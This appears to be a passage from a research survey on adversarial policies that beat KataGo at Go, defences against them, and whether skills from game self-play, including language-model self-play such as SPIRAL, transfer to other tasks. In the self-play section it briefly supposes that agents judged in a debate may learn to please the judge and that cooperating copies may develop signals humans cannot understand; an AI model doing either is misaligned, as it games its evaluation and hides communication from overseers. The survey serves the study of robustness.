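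They repeated the search against the corrected program and found a more serious weakness. Training this attacker took 2,223 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the computation spent on KataGo. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) gives a higher estimate for KataGo's training, which lowers the attacker's share to 10%. The table shows the attacker's results against the original program, without the passing rule.

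| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helped KataGo, but at 10 million visits a single move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

The attacker first leaves some stones that look lost, and KataGo surrounds them with a group that loops round and connects to itself. The attacker then slowly surrounds the loop from outside. In a game described on the attackers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, this takes more than 100 moves. KataGo could save the group at any time by capturing the stones inside the loop, but it usually predicts a win with over 99% confidence until shortly before it loses the group, often until the last move. David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that such programs misjudge looped groups, which are very rare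 in normal games.

The attacker is otherwise a poor player and loses to amateurs. KataGo beats those amateurs, so the three form a strategy cycle. Wang and colleagues see this as a problem for the idea from Czarnecki and colleagues that cycles become rare among strong players. The cycle is compatible with that idea, because the attacker is not a strong player overall. But it shows that an agent far above the widest part of the spinning top can still lose to a strategy from much lower down.

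People can also use the trick. Kellin Pelrine, an amateur player and the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, without help from a computer. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. Players had used KataGo for practice and analysis since 2019, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness before.

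### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the loop attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games against the new version at 4,096 visits, still by capturing loops.

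Tseng and colleagues tested this defence and two others on later versions. They wanted a program that makes no losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would reliably avoid, and that nobody can beat with little computation. The table gives their attackers' win rates at different levels of search. It also gives the computation used to train each attacker, as a share of that used to train the defended program. This includes the earlier training of any attacker they started from.

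| Defended program | Attack | Cost | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Loop | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Loop | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, ninth attacker | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | Loop, new attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
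| Transformer | Loop | 467% | – | – | 78% |

KataGo still lost to new attackers after training on known attacks. The December 2023 version had trained for a year on positions with loops of stones. One new attacker exploited a different mistake, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. Another still won with loops. The developers added positions from both attacks to the training, but another attacker beat the May 2024 version with larger, longer loops.

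Tseng and colleagues then alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. In each defence phase, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every attacker it had trained against, but the ninth attacker found another form of loop. So did a separate attacker that had never met the intermediate versions, although this one almost always failed when KataGo searched more. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the defended version won only 34% of its games against the 2022 version it had started from when each used 4,096 visits.

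The programs from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds had looked fairly robust because the attackers trained against them did badly, but the ninth attacker beat all three. Tseng and colleagues think the earlier attackers had simply got stuck, so their failure was not proof that the programs were safe.

KataGo's network was convolutional, which means it processed the board by combining information from small areas. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits, it played at about the level of the best humans. The original attacker, which had not been trained against it, won 2.5% of games against the transformer at 512 visits. Another version of the attacker, trained further, won 78% against the transformer at 65,536 visits. This shows that convolution was not the only cause of the weakness, but not that the transformer could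 be exploited with little computation, since this attacker used far more than the transformer did.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the mistake, since an opponent that judges groups in the same way never punishes it. But self-play cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. On 24 recorded games from the loop attacker, the attack had a 70% chance of success against the convolutional network and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. Looped groups are rare in human games too, so a lack of examples may matter more than where the examples come from. The mixed network looks promising, but Ju and colleagues tested it on existing attacks, and Tseng and colleagues found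 it fairly easy to defend against any attack that does not adapt.

KataGo has changed a good deal since then. According to its website, a contributor and the company ZhiziGo supplied stronger networks in spring 2026, and the project began switching self-play to transformers that August. Nobody appears to have published an attack trained against KataGo's networks from 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how robust those networks are.

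### Shin Jin-seo against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, lost a game to KataGo and then won two, playing with a two-stone handicap. PC Gamer's headline, *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*, omits the handicap, which is the most important condition. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo, more carefully calls the second game the first official win over KataGo, with two stones.

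With this handicap, Black has two stones on the board before White's first move, instead of the usual one. The advantage is large at this level, though Lantz's *go lives* calls it only slight, roughly one extra move. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), a Chinese account based on the Korean news agency Yonhap, puts Shin's lead at the start of the deciding game at 18.5 points, with a 99% chance of winning. That forecast presumably assumes equally strong players. KataGo had overcome the same handicap in the first game and had beaten other professionals convincingly under it.

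The time limits also favoured Shin, who had five hours a game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's report on the second game, adds that KataGo could not compute during Shin's turns.

Both wins appear to have come from strong ordinary play suited to the handicap. In the second game, Shin chose a long, complicated opening pattern that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. The pattern was a variation of the "flying dagger", which *Adversarial policies in Go* describes as a known weakness of older Go programs. But KataGo had trained on special positions to correct this weakness, and Shin still had to survive a difficult middle game before winning by 4.5 points. In the third game, Shin avoided complicated fights, secured territory and won by 11.5 points.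 None of these accounts mentions a looped group or a sudden blunder like those the trained attackers provoke.

The three-game match therefore gives only a rough estimate of the gap in ordinary strength, and little evidence about exploitability. The best player in the world needed two extra stones to beat KataGo in 2026, while an amateur who knew the trick had beaten an earlier version after giving it a nine-stone head start.

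### What this suggests about Dota 2 and StarCraft II

It is harder to say how OpenAI Five and AlphaStar would have fared against an attack like the one on KataGo. Neither Berner and colleagues nor Vinyals and colleagues report a long attack on a finished, frozen agent, and outsiders never had copies to train against. The closest StarCraft evidence is the severe weakness that Huang and colleagues found in the main agent of their rebuilt AlphaStar league, after just ten days of training.

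OpenAI Five probably had more undiscovered weaknesses than AlphaStar, because none of its training opponents was trained to exploit it. OpenAI did randomise the training games, but its developers chose what to vary, much as KataGo's developers chose which positions to add. Both measures help most with problems that someone has already thought of.

AlphaStar's main exploiters, by contrast, carried out a kind of trained attack throughout its training. Each of the three saved a copy at least every 4 billion steps. Over the roughly 190 billion steps of the full run, that makes

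3 × 190 / 4 ≈ 140

attacks or more, compared with Tseng and colleagues' nine rounds. With so many attempts, and human plans to vary the play, the league probably covered more kinds of weakness. Wang and colleagues also suggest that populations of agents such as AlphaStar's league may be more robust than plain self-play, at a higher cost.

But 4 billion steps is only about 2% of a main agent's training. An attacker given 10%, the lower estimate for the loop attack on KataGo, would have had 19 billion steps and might have found weaknesses that the exploiters missed.

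Human data probably helped AlphaStar against strategies that people know, because its agents kept practising them and its exploiters started from them. Human data offers less protection against strategies that people never use. For example, Ju and colleagues' convolutional network learned from a million human games but was still vulnerable to loops.

Hidden information could make weaknesses more common. KataGo missed the danger even though the whole board was visible, and a StarCraft player can prepare an attack out of sight. An agent that always responds the same way to the same observations is also easy to plan against. OpenAI Five and AlphaStar choose their actions without searching ahead, and search was the only protection that consistently made KataGo harder to beat.

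Weaknesses are harder to find in StarCraft II because an attacker cannot see everything its victim is doing and has to learn to run an economy before it can try anything subtle. Starting from an imitation network would help it learn the economy. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that takes less compute and looks for situations an agent handles badly without training an opponent. An attacker would still need a way to create those situations in a real game.

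## Whether skills learned in games carry over to other tasks

Besides tricks like the one that beat KataGo, an agent may also face a new map, a new rule or an entirely different task. When people call a game-playing agent general, they may mean that it copes with changes to its own game, that its training method works on other problems, or that skill from one game makes it better at a different task. Only the last is transfer. A training method can work on many problems but still require training a new agent from scratch for each one.

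### New versions, maps and heroes

OpenAI Five kept up with ten months of changes to Dota 2, but only by training further after each surgery on its network. This saved time, but it does not show that the agent could have played a new version well on the first day. AlphaStar provides even less evidence that skills carry over, because on the ladder DeepMind used only the four maps that its agents had trained on.

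The most informative experiment concerns the number of heroes. Berner and colleagues trained agents from scratch with hero pools of different sizes, then tested them all in games with the same five heroes. The agent with 80 heroes learned at about 0.8 times the speed of the one with the usual 17, so it needed about 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as much training to reach the same rating. Teams were random, so the chance that a particular test hero was on a team was

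5/17 ≈ 29% with the small pool, and 5/80 ≈ 6% with the large one.

The second agent therefore had about a fifth as much practice with each test hero per game, yet it fell only slightly behind. Most of what it learned early on, such as collecting gold and choosing when to fight, was probably useful for many heroes.

One limit of the experiment is that a single run can be misleading. An agent trained with only the five test heroes should have had an advantage, but it did very badly for its first 4,000 versions, and Berner and colleagues suspect that this run was unstable. They estimated that an agent with 80 heroes and Rerun's resources would need about 20% more training to reach a similarly high level, but warned that the slowdown might grow later. OpenAI's failure to bring additional heroes up to professional level before the OG match suggests that it does. In both cases the agent had practised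 with every hero it played.

OpenAI Five did cope with one change without retraining, the human teammates it had in the Arena.

### The same method on other problems

OpenAI also used Rapid, the training platform behind OpenAI Five, to train a robot hand. *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) describes a simulated hand that learned to turn a block to requested orientations. The policy used an LSTM and learned with PPO, like OpenAI Five. OpenAI's robotics team randomised properties of the simulation such as friction and mass, then ran the policy on a physical hand without further training. The hand reached a median of 13 orientations in a row before it failed or dropped the block. A policy trained without the randomisation had a median of zero.

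The robot hand's success shows that PPO with a lot of simulated experience is useful outside games, and that varied training can prepare a policy for conditions its designers cannot reproduce exactly in simulation. Berner and colleagues compare this variation with the randomisation in their own Dota 2 training games. But the hand had no opponent, so its success is not evidence for self-play. It also learned from scratch, without using any skills learned in Dota 2.

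Vinyals and colleagues at DeepMind similarly described AlphaStar's learning methods as applicable in principle to other complex domains. Some parts clearly are, since the transformer, the pointer network, V-trace and the league contain no rules of StarCraft. DeepMind had first tested V-trace on Atari games and tasks in three-dimensional mazes. Imitation learning and the rewards for following human plans are harder to reuse because they depend on games played by humans.

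Berner and colleagues at OpenAI make a bolder claim, hypothesising that their methods can solve "any zero-sum two-team continuous environment" that can run in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies. Each of these conditions excludes many tasks.

The need for a simulator rules out more tasks than any other requirement. An agent could not get as much practice in a real hospital or market as OpenAI Five got in Dota 2. The robot hand worked despite being trained in an imperfect simulator, but its task involved physics over a short time. A simulated negotiation would need realistic people, or copies of the agent in their place.

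Self-play also needs a clear winner, which Dota's rules determine automatically. In a debate, someone has to decide who won, and the agents may learn to please the judge instead of giving the better argument.

Self-play needs a zero-sum task, because otherwise the two copies of the agent may stop testing each other. In a purely cooperative task, they can develop signals that a human partner does not understand.

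Plain self-play later succeeded in Generals.io and Stratego, which partly supports the hypothesis for tasks that meet the conditions. StarCraft II also meets the conditions, but nobody has shown that OpenAI's approach alone reaches the top level there.

### From hide-and-seek to XLand

OpenAI Five could not attempt most other tasks, because its inputs describe Dota units and its outputs are Dota commands. To test for transfer, researchers need tasks that use the same kinds of inputs and actions as the training game. Exposing the wrestler to wind was a small test of this kind, and OpenAI followed it with a larger one.

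In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team was rewarded for using objects. Over hundreds of millions of games, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes. The seekers then learned to climb in over ramps, and the hiders learned to lock the ramps away before the seekers could move.

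The researchers then trained these agents on five new tasks in the same world and compared them with agents that started from scratch and agents that had first trained alone, with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better than both groups in three tasks: finding a locked box and returning to the starting point, locking boxes in a particular order, and moving boxes to marked places. They did slightly worse than the agents rewarded for exploring when the task was counting objects. They reached the same level as the others in building a shelter but took slightly longer.

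The last result is striking because the hiders had practised building shelters. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents' skills were entangled in the network, which made them hard to reuse. Complex behaviour in a game is therefore weak evidence that an agent has learned something it can apply to other tasks.

DeepMind next varied the game itself. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) described XLand, a three-dimensional environment in which a program generates landscapes, objects and goals. One player might have to hold a cube while another tries to keep it away. Players' goals can conflict, coincide or be unrelated. The training system selected tasks neither too easy nor too hard for the current agent. The final agents had each played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds.

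The agents trained in XLand could take part in hide-and-seek and capture the flag, which DeepMind had kept out of training. They earned at least some reward in nearly all of the test tasks, though that is a much lower standard than playing well. About 30 minutes of further training on a new task often improved their performance considerably. The new games used the same kinds of objects and goals as the training games, so the agents were transferring skills within a large family of tasks. XLand combined competition with variety, so it is unclear from this result which mattered more.

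A later DeepMind agent, AdA, relied less on competition. Its main training used single-player tasks, and its two-player tasks were cooperative. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023) gave it several attempts at each task and a memory that lasted across attempts. Some rules were hidden, such as what two objects turn into when they touch, so the agent had to experiment. On new tasks that the researchers designed by hand, it improved about as quickly as people did. Training on a larger pool of tasks improved the results. An agent can thus learn to adapt quickly without an opponent, at least in this kind of simulated world.

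### Language models that play small games

Language models can be used to test transfer to much less similar tasks, because a poker hand and a mathematics problem can both be given to a model as text. Earlier experiments tested how well language models could play StarCraft II. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) instead used games to improve a model's reasoning on other tasks.

Their models played three short text games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a game with three cards) and a negotiation over wood and gold. Before each move, the model writes out its reasoning. The only reward is the final result, +1, 0 or −1. Since one side often has an advantage, SPIRAL keeps a separate average result b for each role in each game and updates it after every game:

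b ← αb + (1 − α)R, A = R − b,

where R is the result and α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how slowly the average changes. If the first player in tic-tac-toe averages +0.4 and the second −0.4, a win has an advantage of 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second. Without this correction, the models' reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and their scores on general reasoning tests fell.

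Liu and colleagues tested the models on six sets of mathematics problems, a set of difficult science questions and a broad knowledge test. The table shows average scores in per cent. For comparison, other copies of each model learned to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
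| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Every model improved at school mathematics, even though the games contain none. The gains were large for the three base models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions, and small for the other two, which had received more training in following them.

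Liu and colleagues also replaced the learning opponent with fixed ones. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. When the opponent was a version of Google's Gemini, the model's win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. In self-play, the model kept winning only 51–52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, so the games remained challenging.

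To explain the gains, the researchers had another language model label the reasoning in 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, reasoning by separate cases appeared in 72% of the game records and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the game records but only 28% of the solutions. This fits the idea that models reuse certain habits, but it does not show that those habits improved the scores.

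### How much of the gain comes from the games?

A base model may have the skills to solve a problem but fail to reason at length or present the answer properly. Almost any training that fixes this will raise its score, so it is important to know how well the model could do before training.

Published scores for Qwen3-4B-Base before any game training differ widely. On the same 500 mathematics problems, Liu and colleagues measured 73.4%, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) measured 65.8% in *Stratagem*, and Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues (2026) measured 56.4% in *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning*. When Feng and colleagues ran SPIRAL's own code, the game-trained model scored 71.0%, which is lower than Liu and colleagues' score for the model without game training. The prompt and test settings can therefore matter as much as the game training.

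In that repetition, SPIRAL's average gain over the same eight tests was about 4.4 points, less than half the original 10.5. Half of this smaller gain came from one set of mathematics problems, and on another set the score fell from 50% to 45%. Some of these tests are very small. On a 30-question competition paper, three more correct answers raise the score by ten points.

Feng and colleagues' own method, Stratagem, brought the average gain back to about 10 points. It changes the advantage to

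A′ = A · φ + 0.2 · ψ.

GPT-4 reads the game record and sets φ between 0 and 1, according to how abstract and well organised the reasoning is. It sets ψ between −1 and 1, according to whether the reasoning develops from one turn to the next. A win with an advantage of 0.8 counts for 0.2 if φ is 0.25 and ψ is 0. The result suggests that the quality of the reasoning matters more than winning, but using GPT-4 means that a stronger model supervised part of the training.

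Molfetta and colleagues applied self-play only to separate search programs, which they trained on four board games, including Connect Four. They then turned the programs' analyses into written lessons for language models. Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics tests rose from 24.1% to 36.6%. But it also rose to 33.9% when the lessons came from a simple program with hand-written rules, so more than three quarters of the gain required neither self-play nor search.

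The same lessons had almost no effect on some other models. Llama-3.1-8B's average fell from 19.5% to 19.2%. Qwen3-8B gained 3.1 points without extended reasoning, but only 0.1 with it. These results and SPIRAL's small gain on the DeepSeek model suggest that games mostly help models that have not yet learned to use their abilities.

An even simpler explanation is that the reward hardly matters. Shao and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that random rewards could greatly raise the mathematics scores of some Qwen models, but not of Llama models. Liu and colleagues answer that their training against a random opponent collapsed. This only partly answers the objection, because the reward still depended on how well the model played. Deciding the winner of ordinary self-play games by coin toss would be a cleaner test. In an experiment without games, *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*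 (2026) compared rewards for correct answers to logic problems with rewards unrelated to correctness. Only the rewards for correct answers produced gains on other tests. The reward therefore matters in at least some cases of transfer, but whether it matters for transfer from games has not been settled.

The strongest comparison with non-game training is in *GameSmith* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers used language models to write 26 new two-player games, checked the rules by having a second model program each game independently, and added the three games from SPIRAL. A larger model then played the games against itself, and smaller models learned from its written reasoning. Other copies of the smaller models learned from the same amount of text, taken from the larger model's solutions to non-game problems. The table shows average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge,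 logic and spatial reasoning.

| Model | Before | Non-game problems | SPIRAL's 3 games | All 29 games and their variants | All games, then self-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 60.6 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 68.4 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 62.7 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 42.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

For three of the four models, training on the larger collection of games worked better than training on the non-game problems, by about two to three points. This is impressive because 43% of the non-game material was competition mathematics. For Mistral, though, the non-game problems worked better by almost six points, and training on SPIRAL's three games made the model slightly worse.

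In the table, the models' own self-play added only 0.3 to 2.8 points, while imitating the larger model had already added 4.8 to 17. When Li and colleagues removed the reasoning and kept only the moves, Qwen3-4B-Base's average fell to 28.8, so the benefit came from the written reasoning. They did not give the models trained on non-game problems a second stage of reinforcement learning, so the last column cannot be fairly compared with the non-game column.

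Training on games can also make a model worse at some other tasks. *MARSHAL* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a model that could already reason at length, on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi. The model's average on seven tests rose from 60.7% to 62.8%, but its score on difficult science questions fell from 39.4% to 34.9%. The gains were larger, at 3.0 and 3.5 points, when several copies of the model worked together or debated an answer. These settings are more like the games, since the model has to respond to what others do.

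*Game2Real-Bench* (2026) tested whether showing models a single solved game in the prompt would improve their real-world visual reasoning. Average accuracy fell by 1.34 points. The models were not trained on the games, so this is a weaker test of whether skills carry over, but it is another reason not to expect every game to help.

### Competition or variety

The main evidence for competition comes from experiments with fixed opponents. Yuan and colleagues found the same problem as Liu and colleagues. A model trained against a fixed tic-tac-toe expert became better at tic-tac-toe than one trained by self-play, but worse at Connect Four. A model trained against a fixed poker expert scored zero in every other game, perhaps because it could no longer produce legal moves. Both results suggest that it is better to train with a player that learns, but they do not show that the other player has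 to be an opponent. Yuan and colleagues' Hanabi model trained only by cooperating with a copy of itself. It gained slightly more than the poker model when answering alone, and the same amount in the cooperative system.

Skills can also carry over from single-player games. *GlyphBench* (2026) cites an experiment called ViGaL, in which training on arcade games improved models' performance on mathematics and other questions with images. Liu and colleagues note that ViGaL had no second player.

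The evidence that variety helps is more direct. Li and colleagues kept the number of recorded games fixed and changed only how many kinds of game they came from. Qwen3-4B-Base's average score rose from 59.1 with four kinds to 63.5 with 23, and the largest gain came between four and eight. With all 29 kinds, using more than about 1,000 records brought no further gain. Molfetta and colleagues also got better results in mathematics with many rule variants (39.2%) than with their original four games (36.6%).

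In SPIRAL, training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score from 34.0 to 43.4, and training on all three games added only another 1.1 points, so variety does not explain all of the gain. Much of it may come from practising any useful kind of written reasoning, and variety may make the improvement somewhat broader.

Variety also makes self-play harder. SPIRAL's method needs a reliable average result for every game, but Li and colleagues have 336 variants, most of which appear only a few times in training. They therefore combine the results of other current games of the same kind with a forecast based on similar games:

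b = (K · ȳ + κ · m) / (K + κ),

where ȳ is the average of K other games, m is the forecast and κ sets the forecast's weight. With K = κ = 4, an average of 0.5 and a forecast of 0.1 give b = 0.3, so a win counts as 0.7 before a further correction for the position. On all four models, this worked better than SPIRAL's averages, which slightly lowered the scores of two models.

Competition can also be a way to produce variety. In a newer system from several of SPIRAL's researchers, which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) describe in *SPADE*, one model both writes small training environments as programs and learns to solve them. As the designer, it earns

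reward with a hint − reward without it.

If the solver averages 0.8 with a hint and 0.3 without it, the designer receives a reward of 0.5. It receives nothing for an impossible task, where the hint does not help, or for a trivial one, where the solver does not need it. Because the designer gains only from tasks that the solver can learn to do, it is not purely an opponent. With a 30-billion-parameter model, this method scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method with fixed environments across eight tests of mathematics, science, programming and reasoning.

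Training on a variety of games seems more likely to improve performance on other tasks than training with a learning opponent or partner, which mainly keeps a game from becoming too easy. No published experiment has properly separated the two effects. Such an experiment would compare one game with many, and a learning opponent with a fixed one, while keeping the amount of training and the written reasoning equal. It would also need models that already reason well, because the largest gains so far have come from small models that do not.
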